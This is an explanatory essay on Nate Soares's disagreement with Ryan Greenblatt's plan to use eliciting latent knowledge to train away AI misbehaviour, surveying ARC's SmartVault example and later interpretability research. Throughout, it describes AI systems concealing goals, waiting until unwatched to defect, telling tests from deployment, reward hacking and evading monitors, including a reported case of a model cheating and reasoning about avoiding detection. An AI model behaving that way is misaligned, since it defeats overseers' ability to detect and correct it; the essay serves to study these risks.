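# Nate Soares's disagreement with Ryan Greenblatt's plan for eliciting latent knowledge

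## The problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and how the dispute began

On September 29, 2022, Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a short set of notes on Ryan Greenblatt's plan for building a safe and highly capable AI. The plan's main idea is to find out what an AI knows about its own misbehaviour and train that misbehaviour away. Soares expected the plan to fail. He doubted that anyone could extract this knowledge from a very capable system, and he thought the system would probably gain much of its ability outside the training the plan relies on.

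The problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) predates Greenblatt's plan. It comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small organisation under Paul Christiano that works on alignment, the task of making an AI pursue what people intend. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a situation in which an AI must have certain facts somewhere in its internal workings, but the people in charge of it cannot see them. ELK is the problem of getting the AI to report those facts even where nobody can check the answer.

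### The diamond and the camera

Their example is the SmartVault, a building that exists to protect one diamond. An AI operates its many sensors and moving parts because the combinations are too intricate for a person. One component of the AI, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts the footage the camera would show if the vault carried out those actions. People judge samples of this predicted footage, and another model learns to imitate their judgments. The AI then searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted footage should score well.

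Many of the plans the search finds will be too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the footage. If a plan swaps the diamond for a convincing fake or interferes with the camera, the footage still shows a diamond on its pedestal, and a search for good-looking footage would not rule the plan out. More cameras would help somewhat, and Christiano and colleagues think adding them is sensible. But they do not want safety to depend on cameras, because a sophisticated enough plan might fool any number of sensors, and because owners who must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI are already in a dangerous position.

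A predictor that correctly predicts what a doctored camera will show must in some way account for the doctoring, because the footage no longer depends on what is in the room. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose attaching a second output to the predictor, the *reporter* (Soares calls it the "ELK head"), which draws on the same internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. Before approving a plan, people ask the reporter, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, they reject the plan, without needing to understand how the theft would have worked.

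The standard way to train the reporter to answer questions is gradient descent, which measures a network's error on some examples, shifts each of the network's internal numbers slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. People can supply correct answers only for examples they understand, so the simplest training set would come from a vault run by a weak AI, whose attempts at tampering are clumsy enough for anyone to spot. Situations like the ones in the training set are *in distribution*, and situations unlike them are *out of distribution*. A network can have a perfect record in distribution and still go wrong outside it. Skilful tampering, the only case for which anyone needed a reporter, is out of distribution here.

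Two different reporters could answer the question about the pedestal. The *direct translator* translates what the predictor has inferred about the room into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person who watched the predicted footage would believe. Both answer yes if nothing has happened to the diamond, and no if a thief takes it in full view of the camera. If a thief replaces the diamond with a perfect fake, the direct translator answers no, but the human simulator answers yes, because a person watching the footage would think the diamond was still there. Nobody can put this case into the training set with the right label, since the fake would also fool the people who write the labels.

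Let *z* stand for the predictor's internal state and *v* for what a person can see, which is the footage and the list of actions. The direct translator computes some function *T*(*z*) and the human simulator some function *H*(*v*). People understand every case in the training set, so *T*(*z*) = *H*(*v*) in all of them, and any measure of error that compares answers with labels must give both reporters the same score. Gradient descent works by reducing error, so it might arrive at either. Christiano and colleagues argue that it could arrive at the human simulator, not that it will, and that this possibility is reason enough to look for a better procedure.

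Training can even favour the human simulator over the direct translator. The labels are human judgments, so a reporter that imitates human judgment is, in a sense, the exact solution to the training task. Whenever a labeller makes a mistake, the human simulator reproduces it and scores better than the direct translator, which gives the true answer.

Translation is hard because the predictor need not store a fact such as "the diamond is on the pedestal" in that form. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables joined by probabilistic dependencies. A person's net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in the robber's pack" or "out of the country". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for each point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. A direct translator would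 have to search those points for the diamond and set the person's variable accordingly. Christiano and colleagues concede that no real network will be as tidy as a Bayes net, but they argue that if a reporter fails even in this simple case, there is little reason to trust it in a messier one.

The gap between what is true and what people would say also appeared in language models of the time. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives the example of asking a model what happens if you break a mirror. A weaker model answered that the mirror is broken, while a more advanced one answered that you get seven years of bad luck. The second answer imitates what people say but is false, which any reader can tell, unlike in the case of the perfect fake.

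### One counterexample is enough

ARC tests ideas for solving ELK with a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a possible world in which it might fail, including how the predictor works internally and how the people reason. The builder then says which reporter the strategy is supposed to produce in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that it could produce instead. Unless the builder can show that the breaker's story is inconsistent or that training would find the good reporter, the proposal fails and the builder must start again. The breaker's story can be unlikely, but it must describe a clear failure, in which the AI understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer, and in some sense knows that the answer is wrong.

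The breaker defeats the simplest strategy with the human simulator, and can defeat several cleverer strategies too. In one of these, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to deceive other people, and then writes the labels, since the operator knows what really happened. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. If the operator exploits number 9, an observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 will see nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer will get the label wrong, and training will correct it. But the breaker can imagine a reporter that imitates a far more thorough human who checks all hundred. This reporter matches the labels wherever the direct translator does, but still misses an attack that depends on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

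The builder may then bring in AI assistants to teach people the missing science. The breaker replies that gradient descent might produce a network that predicts how proteins fold long before anyone, even with help, could explain why a given protein folds as it does. ARC wants a solution that takes only slightly more computation than training the unsafe system, because otherwise somebody will build the unsafe one. Within that limit, the AI may know things that its overseers have not had time to learn. Finally, the builder may propose that people adopt the best predictive model possible within the limit and reason with that. But that model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a robber, and people who adopted it would no longer know how to answer the question about the pedestal. Christiano and colleagues use the term "ontology identification" for matching a model's internal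 terms to human concepts, and they regard it as a crucial part of ELK. They also consider strategies that leave the data unchanged and add something else to training that favours honest answers, but the breaker has an answer to each of those too.

They insist on the worst case mainly because a method that depends on people being able to outwit the AI could stop working soon after the AI passes human ability, with little warning and little time to find a replacement. They also think the worst case may be easier to study, since one can test an idea on paper in an afternoon instead of waiting for an experiment. However, the game gives little information about how likely a strategy is to work in practice, since a strategy that fails against an ingenious counterexample might still work on every AI that anyone ever builds.

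Christiano and colleagues nevertheless saw no strong sign that they were stuck. They expected significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards a clear view of why the problem is hard. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for any strategy that survived all the counterexamples described so far (*Prizes for ELK proposals*). A proposal could therefore win even if the breaker could defeat it with a new counterexample. ARC received 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and awarded a total of $70,000 for eight of them (*ELK First Round Contest Winners*).

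### MIRI, ARC and a newcomer

The contest drew many young researchers to a very small organisation. In *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, Holden Karnofsky wrote that ARC had only two staff members, Christiano and Mark Xu, and that the contest was mostly a way to find people ARC might hire. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, a survey of the field from later in 2022, lists three researchers at ARC and gives April 2021 as its start date.

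MIRI's leading figures were much more pessimistic about the field's prospects than Christiano was. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its co-founder, wrote in the spring of 2022 that Christiano's complicated schemes had no chance of working, and *ELK shaving*, a sceptical post from that May, endorsed the remark. Soares wrote in *A central AI alignment problem* that he was pessimistic because almost nobody was working on the technical challenges he considered central, not because he thought alignment was extraordinarily difficult technically.

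Christiano disagreed with Soares about how to find out which challenges are central. Replying to him that summer, he defended working on a concrete case until one can see exactly where it gets stuck, and not growing too pessimistic before then. He thought Soares relied too much on a rough intuition about where the hard part lies, which neither experiment nor formal reasoning had yet had much chance to correct. They also judged plans by different standards. ARC's breaker may use any possible world, whereas Soares argued from the world he actually expected, so a plan can do well by one standard and badly by the other.

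Greenblatt's first long contribution, *Framing approaches to alignment and the hard problem of AI*, appeared in December 2021, the same month as ARC's report. It responded to a series of conversations about the difficulty of alignment that MIRI had released shortly before. In it, he described himself as a newcomer, and he told a commenter that until a few months earlier he had read mostly ordinary machine-learning papers. The "hard problem" of his title is that nobody has tools for understanding what the AIs produced by current methods are thinking or intending, or how their decisions depend on their training.

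Part of that is the problem of *inner alignment*. A system is inner aligned if it pursues the objective its developers trained it on, rather than merely scoring well on that objective during training. In a note he later added to the post, Greenblatt said he had become considerably more hopeful about solving inner alignment, either by verification or by relaxed adversarial training. Relaxed adversarial training means training an AI against descriptions or internal states of a dangerous situation, without having to produce a real input that causes it. This note is about as close as his early writing comes to the plan that Soares later criticised.

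Greenblatt later joined Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and Forethought's profile page, *Ryan Greenblatt*, lists him as Redwood's Chief Scientist. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, a conversation with Shlegeris recorded in 2025 and released in January 2026, he put the chance that misaligned AI takes over at about 35%, which is not optimistic by ordinary standards. He and Soares both took the danger for granted but disagreed about what might work.

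The September notes record earlier conversations and describe Greenblatt's thinking as of April 2022. Soares published two other posts between the conversations and the notes. *A central AI alignment problem* came out on June 15 and introduced the "sharp left turn", his name for a point at which an AI's abilities extend far beyond its training while its alignment does not. *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (Soares, 2022) followed on July 12. It reviewed several researchers' proposals, largely through imaginary dialogues, and argued that most of them fail to address that turn. An "Imaginary Ryan" speaks for ELK because, Soares explains, Christiano was on vacation when Soares last tried to understand the subject. Soares warned readers that the imaginary people were not the real ones and that he had probably misunderstood some of their proposals in important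 ways.

The September notes are probably more accurate, because Soares checked his understanding with Greenblatt. The two argued for a while, Soares wrote down what he took the plan to be and showed it to Greenblatt, and they repeated this several times. Christiano commented on early versions. Soares left out the intermediate drafts because he thought positions nobody still held would only confuse people. He had hoped to write two pieces, one restating the plan in terms he understood and one drawing out "if this, then that" statements both sides could accept. The draft sat unfinished for months, and he eventually lowered his standards and published what he had.

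Soares describes the plan in his own words throughout. He presents this as his current understanding and admits that he had not followed Greenblatt's suggestions for extending the plan beyond gradient descent. When a reader asked in the comments whether Greenblatt had written up the agenda himself, Greenblatt replied that he had not posted a write-up.

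## Greenblatt's plan, step by step

Greenblatt's December 2021 post explains why an AI's good behaviour during training gives its developers little evidence of what it will do later. The plan is meant to overcome this difficulty, but the post does not set out the plan itself.

### Why a good record in training is not enough

Greenblatt argued that a capable AI's intentions matter because they determine what it does out of distribution. Many different goals can lead to nearly identical behaviour in training and produce different behaviour only when the AI meets something new. He pointed to experiments in which agents learned to pursue a feature that merely accompanied the reward, and kept pursuing it in new surroundings.

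He also proposed his own experiment, in which an agent is trained in a world with an obstacle that is never worth crossing, because the penalty always exceeds any reward on the other side. The agent learns to keep away, but its behavior in training doesn't show whether it has learned a rule against crossing or weighs the penalty against the reward each time. The experimenters then put a much larger reward behind the obstacle, and an agent that weighs the penalty against the reward will now cross.

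A deceptive AI is a more dangerous case of the same problem. It does well in training because it wants to avoid detection, and its real goal could be anything. Greenblatt wrote that it might work out that training was over by noticing unfamiliar inputs, reasoning from its general understanding of the world, or checking how much time had passed. It could also defect with some small probability at any moment, without evidence that training was over. Developers can't simply reward honesty, because being honest and appearing honest to the overseer earn the same reward.

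By the time Greenblatt finished the post, he thought alignment was harder than he had before. His later, more hopeful note includes two methods, one of which is verification. This usually means establishing that a network behaves acceptably on every input of a given kind. Like relaxed adversarial training, verification deals with the worst an AI might do, which is also where Greenblatt's plan starts.

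An example that neither Greenblatt nor Soares uses may help with the rest. A company wants an AI to read its invoices and send its payments, and auditors check every payment during training. One possible AI wants to pay what the company owes. Another wants to move the company's money into its own account, but it pays every invoice correctly while the auditors might catch it, so both AIs have the same training record.

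### Three assumptions

Soares begins his account with three assumptions about how people will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI whose abilities are about as broad as a person's. According to Soares, Greenblatt assumes that AGI will be "paradigmatic", meaning that it will come from something roughly like gradient descent on a network of fixed design. As Soares understands him, Greenblatt thought it worth learning to align the kind of system people now build in any case, and was not arguing that AGI will arrive this way.

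Developers must also be able to train the first AGIs for more or less any objective they like without falling behind competitors who train for something else. Soares notes that this might require significant feats of "reward-shaping", which means designing rewards that lead a system towards a difficult goal. In the example, an AI trained to pay the company's debts honestly would have to be about as capable as one whose developers cared only about capability.

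Finally, most gains in ability must come from something like gradient descent. This is a stronger assumption than that AGI is paradigmatic, because a system produced by gradient descent could then learn most of what it knows in some other way, such as by reading and keeping notes. The plan uses gradient descent to correct the AI, and this might not correct abilities the AI gained in other ways.

### An ideal objective and an ideal adversary

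For part one of the plan, Soares asks the reader to pretend that the developers have two things nobody has. They have a perfect score for how good any action is, the ideal objective. They also have an ideal adversary, who can find the inputs on which the AI does worst by that score, whatever stage its training has reached. Soares gives no formula, but one can render this part as

min over *θ* of ( max over *x* of *L*(*θ*, *x*) )

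Here *θ* stands for the network's internal numbers, *x* for an input, and *L*(*θ*, *x*) for how badly an AI with those numbers behaves on that input, according to the ideal objective. The adversary handles the maximum by finding the worst input. Gradient descent then handles the minimum by adjusting *θ* so that the AI behaves less badly on that input, and the adversary searches again.

Ordinary training lowers the average of *L* over the training inputs rather than its maximum, and the difference matters greatly for rare crimes. Let *L* be 1 if the payments AI diverts money and 0 if it does not, and suppose it would divert money on one input in ten million. The average is then 0.0000001, and a training set of a million typical inputs would probably contain no theft. But the maximum is 1. If training lowers the maximum to 0, the AI no longer diverts money on any input. An AI waiting for a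 chance to steal must treat some input as that chance, and the adversary would have found that input. This is why Soares might call the resulting system "inner aligned" with its objective.

For example, the adversary might construct a scenario in which it is the evening before a public holiday, the auditors' software is down, and a supplier's new bank details have just arrived. If the AI sends the supplier's money to itself, the ideal objective gives this a terrible score, and gradient descent changes whatever in the network produced it. Some opportunities are much harder to construct, because an AI may hold back until it is sure that nobody can shut it down, and developers can hardly fake the evidence for that during training. Soares mentions this difficulty as part of the plan, along with the suggestion that developers might fake the AI's mental state instead.

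Researchers already train language models in a similar way, with a real adversary in place of the ideal one. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) describes existing methods of "latent adversarial training" as a two-level procedure, in which an inner adversary alters the model's internal state to bring out harmful behaviour and an outer step restores the safe response. In the version that *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses for comparison, the adversary is optimised to raise the model's error on a harmless answer minus its error on a harmful one, and the model is trained to lower that difference. This adversary is far from ideal, since it gets 16 steps per search and can alter the internal state only by a limited amount. The objective isn't ideal either, because it depends on a dataset that supplies a harmful and a harmless answer to each prompt,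 so somebody must already know which is which.

### Replacing both ideals with what the AI knows

The payments AI might misbehave without any person knowing. For example, it might set up a shell company and send flawless invoices in that company's name, which the auditors would approve. Part two of the plan, as Soares reports it, is to solve ELK and use the AI's own knowledge in place of both the ideal objective and the ideal adversary. It should then be enough to correct any misbehaviour as soon as the AI itself knows of it.

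An AI that plans a theft must somehow keep track of where the money will go. Before a payment goes out, the overseers ask the reporter whether the money will reach a firm that did the work. If the reporter is a direct translator, it answers no. The overseers then give the payment a bad score, and gradient descent acts on that score as it would on the ideal one. In the formula, the overseers' judgment, informed by the reporter, replaces *L*. A human simulator would answer yes, and the plan would fail.

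It is less clear how elicited knowledge would replace the adversary, and Soares does not explain it. Presumably a weaker adversary would be enough, because it would only have to create a situation in which the AI starts to consider theft, which the reporter would detect, and would not have to make the AI commit one. But some AIs might never consider theft until they found themselves unwatched. During training, such an AI may have no thought of theft for a reporter to find, so something must still get it to consider theft.

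ARC proposed a somewhat different use for ELK. Christiano and colleagues discuss it mainly as a way to construct a reward that people would be happy for an AI to maximise, which the field calls outer alignment. They warn that even a perfect version of their procedure could produce an AI that behaves well in training and catastrophically once deployed. They believe the techniques that solve ELK would help with this problem too, since in both cases training has to favour an honest system over a dishonest one with the same score. ARC treated that help as a further benefit, but on Soares's account Greenblatt's plan requires it.

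Part two still lacks a solution. Finke (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, calls ELK a key problem in AI safety and tries to build better test cases for it. He trained models to look for security flaws in code and to withhold a solution when they predict the overseer does not know it. He argues that a test model is useful only if it also resists attempts to extract the answer and keeps the ability it is hiding. His strongest model resists extraction substantially better than earlier ones while still withholding solutions and keeping its ability. This is progress on test cases, which are needed before anyone can show that a method solves ELK.

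According to Soares, even if every step succeeded, Greenblatt's plan aimed only for an AI that works well in distribution and at least avoids catastrophic behaviour out of distribution. Suppose the company buys a foreign bank and the payments AI meets contracts unlike any it has seen. The AI might pay late, or refuse to pay without a director's signature, and the plan would still have succeeded as long as the AI did not steal the bank's money. Greenblatt had some hope that the AI would also behave competently in new situations, because correcting it at the first sign of every misbehaviour might teach it good conduct that carries over to them. Soares objects that this limited aim leaves out a large part of the problem.

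### Whether anyone could train an AGI this way

Soares doubts that developers will be as free to choose their training method as the plan requires. Part of his doubt is social and political. He does not think anyone will be able to set the method from the start, because the first AGI may come out of an experimental system that keeps learning throughout its life from a variety of objectives. He expects reality to be "at least that inconvenient". He also doubts that the method would work even if everyone agreed to it, since he does not believe that training purely on the objective wanted in deployment can produce an AGI at all. A network trained only on invoices might become very good at handling them, but it is hard to see why it would become good at everything else.

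Common practice supports him on this last point. Developers first train large language models to predict enormous quantities of text, and only afterwards train them towards the desired behaviour. Adversarial training also tends to come late. For example, the experiment in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* applies it to an existing model for 500 steps.

The plan could still work. If late training can undo goals that formed early, developers could train a network on whatever makes it capable and apply Greenblatt's procedure afterwards. He would then need only a weaker assumption about free choice. But if the payments AI already has the goal of getting the money and understands what training is for, it has a reason to hide that goal as soon as the procedure begins. The political objection is harder to get around, because it holds if even one competitive developer uses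 a different method.

### An AI that does not know it is deceiving anyone

A commenter on Nate Soares's post doubted that elicited knowledge could replace the ideal objective even if ELK were solved. If developers train for a rough goal such as "do what I intend" and search the AI's knowledge for signs that it is deliberately deceiving them, they get at best an AI that does not know it is deceiving them. The commenter thought such an AI would very likely still be deceiving them if training pushed only towards that kind of ignorance.

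The payments AI might come to favour a broker who keeps part of the suppliers' money, because the auditors always approve that broker's paperwork. If the AI kept track of what the broker took, the reporter would reveal it and training would correct the problem. If the AI never tracked where the money went after reaching the broker, it would pass every check and the suppliers would still be underpaid.

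Someone writing for ARC replied that the broad hope is to use ELK to choose actions that keep people safe and give them time and space to develop as they see fit. The actions should also lead to outcomes that future people would approve of, mainly by keeping options open until it becomes clear what those people want. On this approach, the overseers ask the AI whether the supplier received the full amount and whether the company can still get its money back, and they don't need to ask whether the AI is being deceptive.

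Christiano and colleagues call this "narrow" elicitation. The questions must already mean something to the person who asks them, and the right answer must be unambiguous to anyone who understood what was going on. The questions are about the outside world, not about what the AI is "trying" to do or whether it is "lying". Most are about how things came to look the way they do. A chair may look the same as it did a minute ago because nothing has happened to it, or because somebody swapped it for an identical one. An honest reporter need not explain how the swap worked, but it must not say that nothing happened.

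Such questions would catch the broker if the AI knows about the missing money but doesn't think of it as deception, though not if the AI has no idea where the money goes. However, two of ARC's requirements limit how ignorant training could make the AI. ARC has no formal definition of knowledge, but Christiano and colleagues take it as strong evidence that an AI knows a fact if some feature of its computation reliably varies with that fact and the AI does better as a result. They also require a solution to leave the AI about as good at its original task as it would otherwise have been. An AI that handles payments well because it tracks who gets the money would handle them worse if it stopped tracking this. The commenter's objection still holds where the knowledge makes no difference to the task.

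Narrow elicitation does not let anyone ask the AI how good the distant future will be, so Christiano and colleagues suggest a chain of delegation to work out what future people would approve of. A person uses ELK to judge only what happens to them over the next 24 hours, and picks the future version of themselves they would most like to hand the decision to. They might prefer the one who had dinner to the one who missed it. That future person picks a successor in the same way, and the process repeats many times. The AI then takes the action it predicts the last person in the chain would like. It does not have to predict that person's opinions in detail, since for now it can keep people safe and gather resources for them to use later.

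A clever manipulator could corrupt the chain without any link looking wrong. In ARC's example, a person watches a ten-second advertisement designed by a brilliant marketer who cares only about paperclips. Five years later the person decides to devote their life to making paperclips, and sincerely approves of the result. Christiano and colleagues do not expect narrow questions to expose this. They propose comparing many possible futures that would have looked equally good to the person beforehand. In almost all of these the person saw a different advertisement and has no interest in paperclips, so the future in which they love paperclips counts for little. They admit that this averaging can also go wrong. If people stayed sane only in ordinary air and slowly went mad in most other mixtures of gases, averaging over possible atmospheres would favour the judgments of people who had gone mad.

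The person writing for ARC expected two or three big difficulties with this use of ELK, and probably several others. They did not think the reply should persuade anyone. But they also thought this use of ELK was fairly unlikely to be the weakest part of the plan. If it did not work, they expected the cause to be a failure at an earlier step.

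## Whether the reporter and the adversary can keep up with a capable AI

Soares doubts that either the reporter or the adversary would still do its job once the AI is very capable.

### Brain scans through evolution

In the imaginary dialogue of July 2022, Soares has "Imaginary Ryan" argue that gradient descent should be able to decode any intelligence it can create. If so, training a reporter alongside the AI would require little more than training the AI itself.

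Soares answers with the analogy of a scientist who scans the brains of mammals throughout their evolution. The scientist can detect hunger, and in time understands the visual cortex well enough to tell what an animal is picturing. The animals cannot yet grasp the idea of passing on their genes, so the scientist might plan to correct their motives once they can. This goes well as far as the primates. Then one species invents language and abstract concepts, and the scientist's tools for reading images are of little use for reading its thoughts about topology.

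Soares expects a reporter to fail in the same way, just as the AI's abilities start to extend far beyond its training. A reporter for the payments AI might have been trained while the AI represented payments in terms of accounts and invoices. If the AI later reorganises its knowledge around financial concepts that no person has, the reporter may be unable to interpret any of it when the overseers ask where the money is going.

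Soares would also worry about a reporter that did keep up. He thinks decoding an alien and probably very messy mind would take a great deal of ability, perhaps of a kind that people will first get from AIs that have already gone through a sharp left turn. Developers would then have to keep the reporter honest through that same turn, which is the problem they built it to solve.

Christiano replied that ARC wants to keep the reporter up to date while gradient descent changes the model, rather than have a second AI study the first and try to work it out. ARC usually thinks about a single training step. Let *M*ₜ be the model after *t* steps and *R*ₜ a good reporter for it. The task is to find a good *R*ₜ₊₁ for *M*ₜ₊₁, given *R*ₜ. One step changes the model only slightly, so the reporter never has to adapt to a completely unfamiliar model all at once. In Soares's comparison, the scientist would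 adjust the scanner with every generation of animals.

Christiano thought the comparison added little to the claim that ELK might be unsolvable, or that the AI might learn by some route other than gradient descent. He asked Soares to name a specific computation the AI might run, and to explain why it would keep tracking reality in new situations when the reporter did not. When he worked through such cases himself, he saw no fatal obstacle. He also anticipated the reply that the dangerous kinds of thinking are the ones people cannot describe. To test this, he suggested taking a fact about reasoning that people discovered only by luck, and asking whether the reporter would still have worked for people who had never discovered it.

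Another commenter objected that finding a faithful concrete version of the problem may be the hard part, in which case a method that works only on concrete versions automatically fails. Christiano answered that he wanted examples, not necessarily formal definitions. He argued that if a deep difficulty exists, it should appear in some example, and said he had not seen such an example for the sharp left turn.

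Soares never gave the example, and his comparison works only if the scientist's tools fall behind the brains. But Christiano had no procedure for getting from *R*ₜ to *R*ₜ₊₁, and his argument depends on that procedure succeeding at every step. If the reporter turns into a human simulator at step 5,000, step 5,001 starts from a bad reporter, and no question whose answer people can check will reveal the change.

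### Reading secrets from a model's internals

The first experiments were simple. In 2023 Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and found that simple classifiers applied to the models' internal states could usually still recover the right answer. That year Greenblatt also co-wrote a benchmark for detecting "measurement tampering", in which an AI interferes with measurements of its own success, as in the SmartVault. His team's methods beat simple baselines on most of the benchmark's four datasets but left clear room for improvement.

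In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One gave hints about a secret word, another obeyed coded instructions, and the third knew the user's gender. A smaller model then had to guess the secret, much as people would have to oversee an AI more capable than themselves. Tools that read the models' internals helped the smaller model in most settings. The best method, which didn't use the internals, was to write the opening words of a confession and let the model finish it. This exposed the secret more than 90% of the time for the coded instructions and the user's gender.

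The internal tools did worse partly because a model can refuse a direct question without thinking about its secret, which leaves the tools nothing to read. This would also make it harder to catch an AI that doesn't think about theft until it finds itself unwatched. Test models can also make secrets look too easy to find. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues had not mixed unrelated conversations into the training data, and the secret word was unrealistically easy to read. They think secrets that a model picks up over long, varied training might be harder to find than ones researchers plant.

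Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built something closer to ARC's reporter. An activation oracle is a language model that receives another model's activations (the lists of numbers that make up its internal state) and answers questions about them in ordinary language. The researchers trained each oracle on about a million examples, using activations only from ordinary models. The tasks included answering questions about a model's hidden instructions and guessing the text before or after a given point. They then applied the oracles, without further training, to the secret-keeping models of Cywiński and colleagues.

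With one question per case, an oracle identified the coded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals. It identified the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method. This is a real advance, but an overseer relying on the oracle would still have missed the secret word in about four out of five cases.

An oracle can also give a plausible answer without reading the model's activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) presents evidence that oracles may need training on the same data as the model they inspect, which fits the suspicion that they answer from what they learned in training. Such an oracle would resemble the human simulator, since it would tell people what seems likely. The secret word result is some evidence against the suspicion, because the oracle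 had not been trained on the altered models and the prompts did not contain the word.

An oracle also doesn't indicate how sure it is. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways of estimating this confidence on four oracles. The best was to list the possible answers in advance and have the oracle score each one. That suits a question such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, but it won't help an overseer who hasn't thought of the right question. An oracle may also be unable to put a concept into words even when the activations contain it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines such blind spots for particular concepts.

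### A reader that needs no answer key

All these oracles learned from questions whose answers somebody already knew. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to do without the answers. Their method, developed at the AI company Anthropic, uses two copies of the model under study. The first copy turns an activation *h* into a short text *z*, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training reduces the average of

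‖*h* − *ĥ*(*z*)‖²

where *ĥ*(*z*) is the rebuilt activation. A text scores well if it carries enough information to recover what was in the model. Greenblatt and Fabien Roger had independently proposed a similar design in 2023, which they called a "Consistency Lens".

This removes one of the pressures towards the human simulator, because no labeller's mistakes enter the score. But text can score well without being true, or even readable. To get readable text, the researchers first trained the text-writing copy to imitate summaries that another model had written after seeing the original passage. So the copy first learns what an observer would write, and it is unclear how far the later training takes it beyond that. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

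The finished texts make false claims about the passage at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat throughout training. Their broad themes are more reliable than their details. Reading the passage is enough to check a claim about it, but not a claim about what the model intended.

Anthropic also tested the method on a model trained to have a hidden motive to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an automated auditor using the method discovered the motive 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data. With other tools, it succeeded less than 3% of the time. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, cheated on a training task, and the texts described it thinking about how to avoid detection, which is the kind of thinking Greenblatt's plan needs a reporter to catch.

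But the plan also requires the reporter to work throughout training, and this one is too slow. It generates about 500 tokens (fragments of words) for every activation it reads, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it infeasible to run on everything a model produces during a large training run.

The oracles and the text-writing copy all started as copies of the models they read, or of close relatives. This gives Christiano some support, because nobody had to build a decoder of alien minds from scratch. But Soares's worry remains, because a copy of a dangerous AI would also be capable and might share the original's reasons for hiding things. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the text-writing copy may still report honestly, since it is rewarded for describing the activation fully. In the auditing test, the reader began as a copy of a model trained to conceal its motive, and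 it sometimes named the motive anyway, which gives their suggestion some support.

Greenblatt's plan would train a model against its reader's verdicts, which none of these experiments did. Such training would reward the model for any change that improved the verdict, including one that only made the reader wrong. Soares expected people to solve toy versions of the problem and doubted only that the solutions would work against a far more capable opponent, so these results do not contradict him.

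Anthropic does not rely on such tools alone. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that turning internal activity into text is proving tractable and that monitors in use at Anthropic build on it, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Greenblatt's plan would give the reporter that role. The need for such tools is growing because models now do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

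### Looking for the reason behind a prediction

ARC later looked for a method that does not need a second mind to read the first. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* explains the method using that game, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves across empty space, one cell diagonally every four steps.

Suppose scientists do not know the rules and see only two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps. If they were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.1% × 0.1% = 0.0001% of steps. The scientists see this on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times as often, and guess that something travels from A to B. They train a model to predict the sensors, then search inside it for an argument that explains the excess. The argument might be that the five cells of a glider sometimes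 appear and nothing blocks their path.

For each new case, the scientists check whether those two things happened in the model's calculation. If not, the sensors fired for some other reason, such as coincidence or a machine built to fool them. In the SmartVault example, the method would find the usual reason the predicted footage shows a diamond, which is that there is a diamond in the room. It would then flag any plan that produces the same footage for a different reason, even if nobody understood the trick.

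More exactly, ARC treats a new case as suspect if any argument accounts for nearly all of the pattern in the training data, say 99.9% of it, but does not cover that case. This may flag honest cases too. Some arrangements of cells fire off a stream of gliders, and each is a real glider but gets flagged because it formed in an unusual way. ARC accepts that a detector that flags anything unusual would not solve ELK. It hoped to do better by looking for the latest common cause of both signals, which would be the glider itself and not whatever produced it, but was not sure this would work.

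Every case could also look suspect. Any new case has some feature that was rare in training, and one can split an argument into a version for cases with that feature and a version for cases without it. The second version still explains almost all of the training data but doesn't cover the new case. ARC hopes to rule out such splits by restricting what counts as part of an argument.

If all this worked, it would answer Soares's worry that the reporter would itself need aligning, because comparing arguments does not require a capable mind with aims of its own. The method would still have to find the arguments inside a network with perhaps trillions of parameters, whereas ARC's example has two sensors and one kind of object.

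### Convincing an AI that a test is real

A reporter can catch only what the adversary elicits, and Soares doubts that any adversary can stop a capable AI from distinguishing training from deployment.

An adversary can invent invoices and emails for the payments AI, but not next month's news or months of consistent replies from real suppliers and banks. The company would also be foolish to hand over its real accounts as a test. An AI that waits for such evidence may never see a convincing fake.

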